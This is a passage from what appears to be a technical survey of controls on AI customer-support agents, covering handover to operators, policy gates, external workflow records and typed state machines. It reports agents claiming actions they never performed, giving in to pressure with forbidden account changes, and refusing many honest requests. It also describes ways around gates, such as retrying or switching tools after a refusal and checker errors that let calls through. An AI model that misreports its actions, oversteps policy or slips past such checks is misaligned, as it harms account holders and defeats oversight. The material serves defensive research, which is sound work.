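An operator can grow suspicious as an attacker's story changes during a conversation. Operators also get tired, and may waive a check late in a shift that they would have insisted on in the morning. Neither the Clorox complaint nor the SIM-swap test measures either effect. An agent doesn't get tired over a day of conversations, but it becomes less likely to refuse as a single conversation gets longer, as the *BLINDSPOT* results showed. Agents can be suspicious too, but sometimes of honest users. GPT-5.4 resisted SEA's attackers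 better than most models, but it also refused 45% of honest requests.

The consequences of a mistake also differ. An operator who lets in an impostor may lose their job, and their employer may be sued, as Clorox's contractor was. That gives operators a reason to ask a supervisor when in doubt, although they may equally fear complaints from customers they turn away. An agent has no job to lose, and blame for a breach can be disputed. After the Instagram takeovers, the press blamed the chatbot, while Meta blamed a separate piece of code. A company that uses an agent should therefore decide in advance which person is responsible for each check, because the model's supplier, the software team and the support department can blame one another after a breach.

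### Handover to an operator

Most companies want an AI agent to pass difficult cases to a human employee, which gives an attacker a second target. At the simulated retailer, a customer could reach a person by asking for a transfer and confirming the request.

Suppose the agent gives way to an impostor with probability $a$, transfers a share $t$ of the impostors it stops, and the operator gives way with probability $h$. The impostor's overall chance is

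$$P = a + (1-a)\,t\,h$$

If an agent gives in to 5% of impostors and transfers the rest to an operator who gives in to 30%, the lowest rate in the SIM-swap test, about 34% of impostors succeed, most of them through the operator. If the agent transfers only one in five of those it refuses, about 11% succeed. Making the agent stricter barely helps if every refused caller reaches an operator who is easier to manipulate.

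The formula assumes that the operator's decision doesn't depend on what the agent passes on, which is optimistic. An operator who reads in a handover note that the caller has been verified may skip the check, and the note may be false. In 160 Chinese-language tasks, He et al. counted 195 occasions when Claude Opus 4.6 claimed an action it had not performed, such as calling the police. On the other hand, an accurate note that the caller failed two codes could make the operator more careful than usual.

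TACT-Bench can't show which effect is larger, because a transfer ends the conversation and no simulated operator takes over. It does show that stricter controls can send more customers to an operator. When Hashemi Rad and colleagues added a second model that could block account-changing calls, Claude Opus 4.8 transferred 19 conversations before the attack began, up from 1, and GPT-5.6 Sol transferred 29, up from 2. At that point, the customers had made only their honest first request.

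Refusing all transfers would lock out honest owners who can't pass the normal check. But impostors who fail the check also ask for transfers, so they make up a larger share of the operator's callers than of the agent's. The handover should include the system's record of which contact received a code and whether the reply matched, and should mark the caller's claims as unverified. The operator should then complete any missing check, and failed attempts with the agent should count towards the operator's limit.

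## What a check must see, and when it must act

An operator who takes over from an agent needs the right evidence before making the change. Any check on an agent's own actions must likewise have the right evidence before the action takes effect. Researchers have proved what goes wrong when the evidence is inadequate or comes too late, and older work on computer security shows that a check that can only refuse actions can guarantee little.

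### Two conversations, one refund call

Suppose an agent tells a customer exactly what it will refund, the customer writes yes, and the agent requests the refund. In another conversation, the agent requests the same refund for the same order without asking first. Only the first call follows the policy, but the two calls are identical. A check that receives only the call, and not the conversation, has to treat both the same way, so it must get one of them wrong, however sophisticated it is.

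Kang and colleagues calculate the cost of leaving that information out. Let $A$ be the proposed call and $H$ the history before it, meaning the conversation and any earlier tool results. Let $Y$ be 1 if the call follows the policy and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p(H,A)$ be the probability that $Y=1$ given both the history and the call. A check that receives only the call gives it a score $g(A)$ between 0 and 1. Its penalty is the squared difference between the score and $Y$. The lowest average penalty it can reach is

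$$\min_g \mathbb{E}\big[(Y-g(A))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[p(H,A)(1-p(H,A))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(p(H,A)\mid A)\big]$$

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history, for example because the customer's reply was ambiguous. The second is the excess risk from leaving the history out. It measures how much the right answer varies between conversations that end in the same call.

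If half of these refund calls follow real consent, and the history always shows which ones, then $p$ is 1 for half the calls and 0 for the rest, so the first term is zero. The best available score is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 on every call, so the penalty is 0.25. All of that penalty is excess risk, and it is the highest value the second term can reach.

If 90% of the calls follow real consent, the excess risk falls to 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. This figure is an average over an ordinary mix of customers, so it doesn't measure the risk from an attacker. A gate, meaning code between the agent and its tools that can refuse a call, has to turn the score into a decision, and it makes the fewest mistakes by letting all these calls through. That lets every attacker through too, because an attacker's calls all belong to the 10% without real consent.

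A check can work from a record instead of the whole transcript. If it receives a record $R$ along with the call, the excess risk becomes $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(p(H,A)\mid R,A)]$, which is zero whenever the record settles the question. For an identity check, a short entry could be enough if it shows that the system sent a code to the contact on file for this account and the caller's reply matched. Consent is harder to record this way because customers give it in their own words. When Kang and colleagues hid the dialogue from a checking model but left it the tool results, the agent completed none of the airline changes it should have made, compared with 26% when the model had both. A company could avoid relying on the dialogue by showing the customer the exact change with a button to confirm it.

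The design of the tools also affects how much a call reveals. Software can check 14 of the 43 airline requirements from the call alone, but *PolicyGuide* finds that it can check none of the 28 shop requirements and only one of the phone company's 50. An airline booking call contains the whole reservation, so code can count the passengers in it. The shop's calls mostly refer to an order by its number, and the facts needed for a check are in the database.

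### The first wrong step

A check that has all the information it needs can still run too late. *PolicyGuide* proves that a check can guarantee that an agent follows a procedure only if the check runs before every action that could be the agent's first departure from that procedure.

The proof starts from a definition. A conversation is valid so far if some continuation would still complete the procedure correctly. A first departure is an agent action, which can be a message as well as a tool call, that turns a valid conversation into one that no continuation can put right. Let $D$ be the set of all first departures that could occur, and $C$ the ones that the check runs in time to stop. If the check never misjudges and the agent can't get around a refusal, every conversation stays valid exactly when

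$$C = D$$

A conversation is valid as long as it can still end correctly. It starts out valid, and only the agent's actions can change that, because customers' messages and tool results can't break the agent's obligations. If the check refuses every departure, the conversation therefore stays valid throughout. If the check misses even one possible departure, some conversation can become invalid at that point, and no later check can repair it because it can no longer end correctly.

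The result follows almost directly from the definitions. In practice, it means a designer should list the possible first departures instead of listing only the tools that look dangerous. The table applies the result to an account recovery in which the agent sends the code to an address the caller has just supplied.

| Agent's action | Is the procedure still valid? | Does a check on account-changing calls run? |
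|---|---|---|
| Finds the account | Yes | No |
| Sends the code to the caller's new address | No, this is the first departure | No |
| Compares the caller's code with the one sent | No | No |
| States the change and asks for a yes | No | No |
| Changes the email address | No | Yes |

The check in the last row might still prevent the takeover if it compares the code's destination with the contact on file. If it confirms only that a code matched and the caller agreed, it will approve the takeover.

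The check may never run if the agent sends a password-reset link instead of a code, as in Meta's account of the Instagram takeovers, because the caller then sets the new password on the company's website. Messages can also cause harm without a tool call, as when a phone-company operator helped a Princeton caller guess a date.

The theorem treats all departures alike, but some are much worse than others. If the workflow allows restarting, the agent can discard a code that went to the wrong address and send another to the contact on file. It can't take back a reset link that an attacker has used. A company that can't check every action should therefore start with those it can't reverse, including sending anything that gives access to an account.

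The system in *PolicyGuide* doesn't meet the theorem's condition. It runs its check after each customer message and again when it intercepts an unauthorised account-changing call, so an agent that looks something up can then depart from the procedure before the customer's next message. The paper therefore presents the system as a way to reduce risk, without an unconditional guarantee.

### What refusal can and cannot do

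The idea of checking every action before allowing it is much older than AI agents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described a "reference monitor" that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor has to resist tampering, run every time, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

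Anderson faulted one Honeywell operating system partly because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for such an analysis. A language model that judges tool calls fails this requirement by a wider margin, since nobody can test it on every possible conversation. A few lines of code that compare two addresses could meet all three requirements, provided every route to the account goes through them. A gate on the chat agent does not run every time if people can switch to a phone system that bypasses it.

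Anderson also left user identification out of the concept, assuming it had already been done. In account recovery, the user's identity has yet to be established. A gate can block an email change until a code matches, but it can't make the code better evidence of identity.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers a monitor that follows a program's steps and stops the program when the next step would break a rule. It shows that such a monitor can enforce only "safety properties", which are rules that some bad event never happens. Every violation of such a rule occurs at a definite point. For example, "Never change the email address before a code has matched" is a safety property, but "Always notify the account holder after a recovery" is not, because the agent could always send the notice later.

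Schneider illustrates the limit with a customer who pays for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else until it provides the service, but the seller can still do nothing. Similarly, a support agent could change an email address and then end the conversation without sending the notice. A gate that only refuses calls could not prevent this, because the agent makes no further calls.

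A deadline doesn't necessarily solve the problem. "Notify the account holder within an hour" is a safety property, since the violation happens when the hour ends. But Schneider points out that a monitor can't enforce such a rule either, because stopping the program doesn't stop time from passing.

Refusal works better when the missing step comes before an action the agent needs to take to finish its task. If the gate refuses an email change until a code has matched, the agent must complete the identity check first. Refusal gives the agent no such reason to complete a step that comes last. For example, the phone-company policy in τ²-bench requires the agent to take a payment and then verify that the bill shows as paid. A check that runs before the payment cannot enforce that verification. The simplest remedy is often to build the last step into the tool. If the function that changes an email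 address also sends a notice to the old one, the agent can't forget to send it.

Another remedy is to hold an action instead of refusing it. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A gate that has to decide before each irreversible payment can't enforce this rule without blocking payments that would have been confirmed, but a monitor can enforce it by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives. *Kairos* (2026) applies this approach to AI agents and notes that the monitor must tell the agent when it refuses a held action, so that the agent doesn't continue as if the action had happened. A support desk could hold an email change for a day after notifying the old address, giving the owner time to object. Honest customers would also have to wait a day, and some of them can't read mail at the old address anyway.

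A proof of safety doesn't show that customers can get anything done, because a gate that refuses every call never breaks a safety property. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of these methods, likewise concludes that blocking unsafe actions one at a time doesn't ensure that an agent completes its task safely.

### Assumptions that fail in practice

The coverage theorem assumes that the check always judges correctly. Ray proves that a fallible judge faces a trade-off between blocking proper calls and missing violations. The information available to the judge determines the best achievable trade-off, and no combination of judges using the same information can beat it. Better information can improve this limit and never worsens it.

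Mistakes also add up as a company adds checks. If a judge wrongly refuses 2% of proper actions, independently each time, and runs before each of six steps, about 11% of honest customers will be wrongly refused at least once. The coverage theorem is a reason to add checks, but each check made by a fallible model adds another chance of wrongly refusing an honest customer.

**Enforcing refusals.** *PolicyGuide*'s gate intercepts the first unauthorised account-changing call after each customer message but lets later ones through until the next message. In tests where the researchers forced the agent to retry at once, all 182 repeated calls went through. The system also lets the agent continue if the checking model returns an error. These choices keep conversations moving, but a caller who persuades the agent to persist can get it past the gate. Requiring human approval doesn't always prevent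 an action either. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that in five of six widely used agent frameworks, an action could take effect while the system was still waiting for a person to approve or reject it.

A check depends on a correct specification. Schneider's example is a rule that forbids a program from sending messages after it reads a file. The rule works only if its author has identified every way the program can send a message, including obscure ones. A support desk has the same problem if its rule covers one-time codes but omits reset links.

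Even a fairly careful translation of a policy can leave gaps. Kang and colleagues had a model turn the airline policy into a checklist, with a second pass to catch mistakes, and then compared the result with the policy by hand. The checklist expressed 34 of the 43 requirements exactly and eight partly. It omitted the rule that a customer can't change cabin class after flying part of the trip, and it gave some passengers three free bags instead of four. Most of the errors would block proper calls, but the missing rule could let a forbidden change through. Even a judge that applied the checklist flawlessly would repeat these errors if it had nothing else to work from, so Kang and colleagues also give their checking model the original policy. This reduces the danger but leaves the model to resolve any conflict between the two.

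### Reading what the attacker wrote

The refund example favours a check that reads the conversation, but the attacker writes part of that conversation. The extra information can make a real model's judgment worse if the model treats a false claim as true, though it couldn't harm an ideal judge, which would give each claim the weight it deserves. Ray adds that error rates measured on ordinary conversations don't apply once an attacker can alter what the judge reads, so a threshold that worked in testing may be too lenient under attack. In tests by Kang and colleagues, a false claim of supervisor approval reduced the number of tasks on which the protected agent refused reliably from 24 out of 24 to 21, though a drop that small could be due to chance.

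How much a check should rely on the caller's words depends on what it is meant to establish. The customer's own words are the right evidence of consent, because only the customer can consent to a change, but they are poor evidence that the caller owns the account or bought insurance. *PolicyGuide* similarly instructs its checking model to confirm facts and eligibility with a tool result, but lets it rely on the customer's messages for choices and consent.

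That rule still depends on the model to keep the two kinds of evidence separate while reading both. A stricter design would use ordinary software to check identity and eligibility against the company's records, and use the model only to judge whether the customer agreed to the exact change. An impostor who fooled the model about consent would still need the verification code sent to the contact on file.

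## Experiments with workflow state kept outside the model

Ordinary software can check identity before an account change only if it has a record that the caller can't write to. External state is such a record. Code outside the model stores it and updates it only when a tool returns a result. If a caller claims that a supervisor has already checked their identity, the claim becomes part of the conversation but doesn't change the record.

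### From instructions to records

Early systems of this kind were built mainly to help agents finish tasks. *StateFlow* (2024) treats a task as a finite-state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states. The current state determines which instructions the model receives, and a rule or another model call picks the next state. *SOP-Agent* (2025) turns a written operating procedure into a graph that limits what the agent can do at each point.

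*FlowAgent* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) adds controls that advise the model before it acts and can reject what it proposes. In the paper's example, a user booking a hospital appointment impatiently asks for the result before the agent has booked anything. A model might invent a confirmation, but the controls stop it from announcing a result until the booking step has taken place.

*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) is stricter about evidence. Its code keeps a ledger of customer, order and reservation records, and fills it only from successful lookups. Even after the agent changes an order, the ledger keeps the old version until the agent looks the order up again. Before any account-changing call, the code compares the call with the ledger, then allows it, sends it back with a reason or blocks it.

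In one test, a customer demanded a refund on a basic-economy ticket and said they would not accept a refusal. The ledger showed the customer had no insurance and had booked too long ago, so the code blocked the cancellation. The customer then asked to add insurance retroactively, but the agent refused that too.

The table shows Pass^4, or success in all of four tries, without and with the ledger.

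| Model | Airline | Shop | Phone company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 44% to 52% | 25% to 41% | 72% to 64% |
| GLM-5 | 40% to 56% | 26% to 35% | 51% to 62% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 36% to 40% | 7% to 21% | 54% to 59% |

The shop and airline results improved for every model, but at the phone company, success on a single try fell by 4 to 14 points for all three models. In nearly all the failed phone-company runs with the ledger, the agent had left out a required action, which a gate that only refuses calls can't prevent.

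Some ordinary customers in Uddin and colleagues' tests argued with the agents, though the study included no attackers. In the airline tests, agents sometimes gave in and made a forbidden flight change or cabin downgrade. The gate had only ten airline rules and could not stop violations of any others.

The ledger also holds facts about the account, which differ slightly from a list of completed steps. To cover an identity check, it would need a tool that reports where a verification code was sent and whether the caller's answer matched.

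### Showing, telling and enforcing

In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) tested whether an agent only needs to see an accurate record of the task's state or whether the record must control what the agent can do. They kept the task the same and changed only how the record reached the agent.

The agent managed an invented purchasing project with ten steps, such as requesting quotes and choosing a vendor. Over 44 messages, a scripted user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one, and brought up finished work again. The agent had to do each step once, after its prerequisites, and repeat it only if explicitly ordered to. To carry out a step, it wrote a line with the step's code and the number of the current request, which a program could check exactly. A single mistake meant the run failed.

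There were four versions:

- **Transcript:** the agent had only the project plan and the conversation.
- **Checklist:** each message also came with an accurate list of which steps were done, waiting or cancelled.
- **Directive:** a separate model call worked out which step the user meant, and code added one line telling the agent whether to do it.
- **Gate:** the agent received the same directive, and code also refused any step that the record ruled out.

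| Version | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Directive | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Gate | 98% | 95% | 98% |

Each figure comes from 128 runs. Without reasoning, success rose with every increase in control. When the larger model reasoned before each reply, it did far better from the transcript alone, and no difference between neighbouring versions was statistically clear. On a longer project with 15 steps, the transcript version's success rate was still 63% even with reasoning, compared with 93% for the gate.

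The checklist scored low partly because the agent sometimes quoted a step's code while declining to repeat the step, and the main scoring counted this as doing the work. When Zhang and colleagues excluded such cases, the first column became 50%, 79%, 90% and 98%. The order is the same, but only the improvement from transcript to checklist remains statistically clear. An accurate checklist may therefore help more than the main scores indicate.

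The gate's 98% score is also weak evidence about the agent. A simple program that tried to carry out every request, without remembering anything, scored 99% behind the same gate. The score measures whether the record is correct. This helps security because the protection does not depend on the model's judgement while a caller is pressuring it.

The failures show that displaying a record to a model doesn't ensure that the model will follow it. In one run, the agent acknowledged that the checklist marked a step as done, then repeated the step. More often, the agent treated a new request for finished work as a new order. It confirmed that the prerequisites were complete and went ahead without asking whether the work was still needed.

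The model's own earlier replies mattered more. In a follow-up test, the larger model repeated a finished step in 21% of replies. Adding the checklist reduced this to 10%, and adding the directive reduced it to 1%. Deleting the earlier reply in which the model had done the step raised the rate to 79%. If AI support agents rely on their own messages in the same way, an agent that wrongly writes "the code matches" may later treat that sentence as proof.

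Zhang and colleagues also let the agent write its own status list, which nobody checked. The agent succeeded in 70% of runs with this list and 55% with the accurate checklist, or 81% and 79% under the alternative scoring. The result is less attractive than it looks, because the scripted user never tried to put anything false on the list. On a support desk, a caller who talked the agent into writing "identity confirmed" would have that entry shown back to the agent at every turn.

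A related weakness is that a caller could try to imitate a directive. Directives worked best in the user's message, where the caller also writes, and moving them to the system prompt cut success from 84% to 39%. The experiment did not test forged directives, but the gate offers some protection against them because it checks its own record.

### When the record is wrong

A gate enforces the recorded workflow state even when the record is wrong. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately added errors to the record, the gate's success rate fell from 98% to 72% with an average of 0.8 errors per run, and to 41% with about two. In runs with a single error, falsely marking a step as done caused failure every time, usually because the agent then skipped work it still had to do. On a support desk, a false "identity verified" entry would be worse because it would give an unverified person access to the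 account.

Ordinary variations in wording also made the gate less reliable. The gate used a model to match each message to a step, and the scripted requests used a small set of phrases. After another model rewrote the requests, the matching remained about 98% accurate, but the gate's success rate on the 15-step project fell from 100% to 78%. Each run includes many requests, so even a 2% error rate makes many runs fail. The transcript and checklist versions showed no clear change. Real customers' wording varies far more than the wording in this test.

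Even with a correct record, the gate can allow steps that the user didn't request. In a version with real tools, the smaller agent sometimes responded to a premature request by completing the missing prerequisites unasked and then doing the requested step. The gate allowed every call because the calls came in the right order. Refusing any step that the user had not requested raised success from 88% to 96%, though with 50 runs per version this could be chance. An identity check is safer from this problem if it needs something only the account holder has, because the agent can't complete it alone.

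### Gains at the airline, losses elsewhere

Zhang and colleagues next added a gate to the airline domain in τ²-bench. A model turned the airline's policy into 16 rules, and code checked each account-changing tool call against those rules and the current database. They ran 100 conversations with each version, using Qwen3-235B as the agent.

| Version | Tasks completed correctly | Rule-breaking changes made |
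|---|---|---|
| No gate | 39% | 26 |
| Relevant facts and rules shown | 52% | 4 |
| Call refused once, allowed on a retry | 49% | 8 |
| Call refused every time | 54% | 0 |

The gain from 39% to 54% is probably real, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 26 points. The three versions that used the rules are too close to rank by tasks completed, but they differ in which calls they allowed. In the version whose gate allowed a refused call on a retry, the agent retried nine times after 30 refusals, and eight of those retries still broke a rule. The simulated customers had usually been pressing for the change. In one case, the agent cancelled a booking "since a verbal assurance was made by a colleague", accepting the familiar claim of earlier approval. These were ordinary simulated customers, not attackers trained to get around the rules.

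The strict gate reduced the number of conversations with a wrong change from 54 to 35. Many of the remaining 35 involved the wrong flight or payment method in a request that was otherwise allowed, which the rules could not detect. The rule set used in the test blocked none of the 49 changes in the benchmark's own solutions, but another set that the model generated from the same policy blocked ten.

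Qwen3.6-35B gained almost nothing from the gate, going from 73.0% to 75.5%, a difference well within chance. The model is smaller than Qwen3-235B but was the stronger agent on this test. Without a gate, only 7 of its 200 conversations contained a violation that the rules could catch, compared with 24 of 100 for Qwen3-235B. A company can estimate the benefit in advance by running the rules over old transcripts and counting the calls they would have blocked. Ordinary transcripts would understate the gate's value against attackers, who look for calls that honest customers rarely request.

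Enforcement hurt performance on PM-Bench, which tests whether an agent remembers to carry out planned tasks during a simulated week. Each task is due when a cue appears, such as an event or a time of day. The gate let the agent act only when a separate model call classified the cue as present. The scores below combine how many due tasks the agent caught with how many of its actions were right. A perfect score is 1.

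| Version | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Checklist | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Directive | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gate enforcing the model's judgement | 0.70 | 0.55 |

With the smaller model, the gate refused about 22 actions per run, even though about 17 of those actions were correct. These are averages over four runs of the same simulated week, so a different week might give different numbers. The cause is fairly clear, though. The model behind the gate recognised only 37% of the tasks that were due, and the gate refused actions for the tasks the model missed.

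An identity check that matches a code avoids this problem, but a gate that uses a model to judge whether "fine, whatever" counts as consent could also turn away honest customers.

### How PolicyGuide works

*PolicyGuide* describes a system that combines a record held in code with a model that judges progress. Its designers had previously built PolicyGuard, which uses a second model to check account-changing calls just before they run. PolicyGuide acts earlier, guiding the agent through the steps that lead up to such a call.

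Before deployment, GPT-5.4 converts the company's policy into a graph. Each point on the graph, called a node, specifies an action, who must take it, and what counts as completing it. Every account-changing tool that the policy allows has a node that unlocks it. The airline graph has 158 nodes. Programs check the graph for errors such as unreachable steps. The designers also compared the graph with the policy by hand but did not edit the graph.

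During a conversation, the system runs through the same routine after each customer message:

1. A checking model reads the policy, graph, conversation, tool results and saved record, and matches the customer's requests to those already open.
2. For each request, it starts at the saved position and judges whether that node's condition is met. If so, it moves to the next node, and it stops at the first one that isn't complete.
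3. It writes an instruction for the missing step.
4. Code saves the new position and the list of unlocked tools, rejecting any node or tool that doesn't exist.
5. The agent receives the instruction and decides what to do.

If a customer asks for a particular flight and the agent tries to book it immediately, the system first directs the agent to ask for the customer's user ID, then to look up the profile. Later instructions cover the trip details, payment, insurance and final confirmation. The booking tool unlocks only after these steps.

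In PolicyGuide, code therefore stores the current workflow step, but a model determines which step that is. In the purchasing experiment, by contrast, the workflow advanced only when a program found a valid receipt. PolicyGuide's checking model is supposed to require tool results for facts, but no program confirms that it did. If the model accepts a caller's story as proof of identity, the code will save the wrong step, and the next check will start from there.

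### Results with honest customers

*PolicyGuide* compares the system with PolicyGuard and an unguarded agent on the full set of τ²-bench tasks, using GPT-5.4 as both agent and checker. These are the Pass^4 results:

| System | Airline | Shop | Phone company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded | 46.0% | 59.6% | 19.3% |
| PolicyGuard | 58.0% | 60.5% | 20.2% |
| PolicyGuide | 62.0% | 61.4% | 61.4% |

The 42-point improvement over the unguarded agent at the phone company is far too large to be due to chance. The 16-point improvement at the airline is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 30 points, and the gain at the shop is two tasks out of 114. PolicyGuide is clearly better than PolicyGuard only at the phone company.

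The likely reason is that the phone company's rules depend much more on the order of steps. Under 27 of its 50 requirements, the agent must see the result of an earlier step before acting, compared with two of 43 at the airline and one of 28 at the shop. Account recovery also depends on the order of steps, because an agent has to send a code, get an answer and compare the two before it changes anything.

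Much of the gain came from completing changes that customers were entitled to. In 24 of the airline tasks, the agent had to refuse a change. PolicyGuard was correct in all four tries on all 24 tasks, PolicyGuide on 22 and the unguarded agent on 18. The sample is too small to show that PolicyGuard is better at refusing, but it provides no evidence that following the whole workflow makes refusals more reliable.

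The researchers also measured whether the agent followed the phone company's procedure. Two of them separately wrote down the required checks and their order, then agreed on a final list. A run counted as valid only if it ended correctly and included every applicable check in the right order. The unguarded agent had 28 valid runs out of 160 (17.5%), compared with 21 (13.1%) with PolicyGuard and 90 (56.2%) with PolicyGuide.

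That is a large improvement, but the agent still missed a check or did one out of order in 52 of the 142 runs where PolicyGuide reached the right outcome. Honest customers would not notice these errors, but an attacker might be able to exploit some of them, depending on which checks the agent missed.

The researchers removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. One version put the graph in the agent's prompt, with no outside checker or saved record. Another kept the checker but gave it the written policy instead of the graph. The shop and phone company columns cover 40 tasks each, and the last column counts valid phone company runs.

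| Version | Airline Pass^4 | Shop Pass^4 | Phone company Pass^4 | Valid runs out of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded | 46.0% | 57.5% | 25.0% | 28 |
| Graph in the prompt | 48.0% | 35.0% | 32.5% | 63 |
| Checker with written policy | 52.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% | 68 |
| Full system | 62.0% | 72.5% | 67.5% | 90 |

Putting the graph in the prompt more than doubled the number of valid phone company runs, but it did not make the agent more reliable at completing permitted changes, and the agent did considerably worse overall at the shop. When this agent reached the right outcome, it had followed the full procedure 81% of the time, compared with 63% for the complete system. The graph therefore influenced how the agent worked even without outside control, but the agent finished far fewer tasks.

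The full system gained 15 points on these 40 shop tasks but only 2 on all 114, so the smaller set overstates the gain. Its advantage on the phone company tasks is large on both sets. FlowAgent, running on a version of the same graph, scored 35% on the 40 phone company tasks, about the same as the checker with the written policy. PolicyGuide's designers set up that comparison, and FlowAgent's own developers might have achieved a higher score with it.

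The airline graph also helped other agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 48% to 68%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 72% to 78%, the same score it had with PolicyGuard. Each agent was paired with a checker of the same model type, so these results don't show whether a cheap agent would benefit from a better checker.

### Results under attack

The same researchers ran CRAFT, the simulated attacker that builds a false premise from the company's policy, on 20 airline tasks with four attempts at each. CRAFT succeeded in 16 of 80 attempts (20.0%) against the unguarded agent, 10 (12.5%) against the agent with PolicyGuard, and 7 (8.7%) against the agent with PolicyGuide.

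The three-attempt difference between PolicyGuide and PolicyGuard could easily be chance. The difference between 16 and 7 is stronger evidence of an effect. If PolicyGuide had no effect and all 80 attempts were independent, a gap at least that large would appear about 7% of the time. But attempts at the same task tend to end alike, so they provide less information than 80 independent attempts would. PolicyGuide probably helps against this attacker, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

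*PolicyGuide* reports that the system prevented 91.3% of the attacks, but the unguarded agent already stopped 64 of 80. The choice of model may matter more than the guard. CRAFT succeeded in 70% of attempts against an unguarded GPT-4o in the original tests by Nakash and colleagues, although differences between the two set-ups may explain part of the gap.

CRAFT also wasn't designed to exploit the gaps in PolicyGuide's gate. The gate switches off after one refusal until the next customer message, and it allows calls if the checking model fails. When the researchers forced the agent to switch to a different forbidden account-changing tool after a refusal, the second call went through in all 13 cases. Unauthorised transfers to a human stayed blocked even when the agent repeated them. These tests show that the gate can fail, but not how often a real agent would retry. In the airline experiment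 by Zhang and colleagues, eight of the 30 refusals ended in a rule-breaking call. That is only a rough guide, because the refusal message in that experiment said a second try would work, and PolicyGuide's does not.

Both openings are easy to close. The gate could keep refusing until the record changes, and it could treat an error as a refusal. Honest customers would then be blocked whenever the checker broke down, which is acceptable for changing an email address but perhaps not for changing a seat.

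Closing them would not help if an attacker deceives the checking model, which still judges every node. The arrangement in the purchasing experiment, where a step counted as done only with a valid receipt, is safer for an identity check.

PolicyGuide's frequent checks also added between $0.34 and $0.56 per conversation and made conversations more than five times as long. The average shop conversation went from 35 seconds to 194. In 10 of the 18 failed phone company runs, the agent transferred the customer to a human although the policy allowed a repair. On a real support desk, those customers would join the queue for an operator, along with any impostors the agent had refused.

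## Typed state machines and rules written as code

A gate refuses an out-of-order call after the agent has made it. In a typed state machine, an older and stricter programming technique, an operation doesn't exist until the steps before it are complete.

### Typestate and session types

A type specifies what kind of thing a value is and which operations make sense on it. A language that checks types will reject a program that tries to divide a date by a street address, often before the program runs. Ordinary types can't express rules about order, though. For example, a program can read a file only while it is open, but the file has the same type whether it is open or closed.

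Typestate, which Robert Strom and Shaula Yemini described in 1986, makes the available operations depend on an object's current state. For example, a file has a "read" operation only while it is open. Following the same pattern, an account recovery would start with "send code" and "check code", and "change email address" would become available only after a code had matched.

Session types, which date back to Kohei Honda's work in 1993, apply the idea to communication between programs. A session type lists the messages in order and the type of data each one carries, such as "send an integer, receive a boolean, end". A checker confirms that each program follows its side of the exchange.

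Both techniques assume that a checker can examine every party's code in advance. A language model has no such code, since it chooses its next tool call during the conversation, and a caller can type anything. The software around the model therefore has to enforce the order of steps at runtime.

### How Concordat restricts an agent

Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, describes a Python library that does this. A developer writes the agent as a class, which is a template for objects, and writes each tool as one of the class's methods. A label on each method gives the state in which the tool is available and the state it leads to. The paper's example is an agent that issues refunds:

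| Current state | Tool available | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Verify identity | Verified, or denied if the check fails |
| Verified | Propose a refund | Awaiting approval |
| Awaiting approval | Ask a person to approve | Refunded, or denied if the person rejects it |
| Refunded or denied | None | None |

Formally, a protocol is

$$P = (S, A, s_0, F, \delta)$$

where $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions, $s_0$ the starting state and $F$ the set of final states. The function $\delta(s,a)$ gives the states that action $a$ can lead to from state $s$, and the action is legal in $s$ only if $\delta(s,a)$ is defined. In the refund agent, $\delta$(start, verify identity) is the set {verified, denied}, and the tool's result decides between them.

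Concordat checks the protocol when the developer defines the class. It rejects the protocol if any state is unreachable or has no route to a final state. The second check ensures that there is always a legal way to finish. The agent may still never take it, because a monitor that can only refuse actions can't make the agent act.

During a conversation, the library gives the model only the tools allowed in the current state and accepts one call at a time. If the model calls any other tool, the library returns an error before any of that tool's code runs. In the first live run, a model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer on its list. Sikaroudi then added a note to the prompt explaining that tools appear step by step.

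Some steps require a person's approval. The agent can request it, but only the company's approval function can return the decision, and approval and rejection lead to different states. The protection depends on what the approver sees. The message in the refund example contains only the amount, so an approver who saw nothing else could not tell that the refund was for the wrong customer.

Concordat also checks agents that developers build by extending an existing one. It ignores the new steps and checks whether the remaining ones still form a legal run of the original protocol. If a developer adds an "instant refund" tool that jumps from the start to the refunded state, the library rejects the new class because the agent would reach "refunded" without verification or approval. It also requires that any step assigned to a person stay assigned to a person. But the check compares the order of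 steps, not what each tool does, so it would accept a replacement identity check that always succeeded.

### A customer who won't say yes at first

Sikaroudi tested a much simpler protocol on the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. It had two working states, before and after the customer's confirmation. The agent could look things up in either state but could change a booking only in the second. A customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" moved the agent into the second state, and any other customer message returned it to the first.

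The simulated customers were in a hurry. The first time the agent asked them to confirm a change, they told it to make the change and stop asking. They would say yes if it asked again, so an agent that did could still complete every task.

| Model | Version | Runs passed | Runs with an unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard agent | 112 of 128 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 |
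| GPT-4.1 | Standard agent | 20 of 50 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 |

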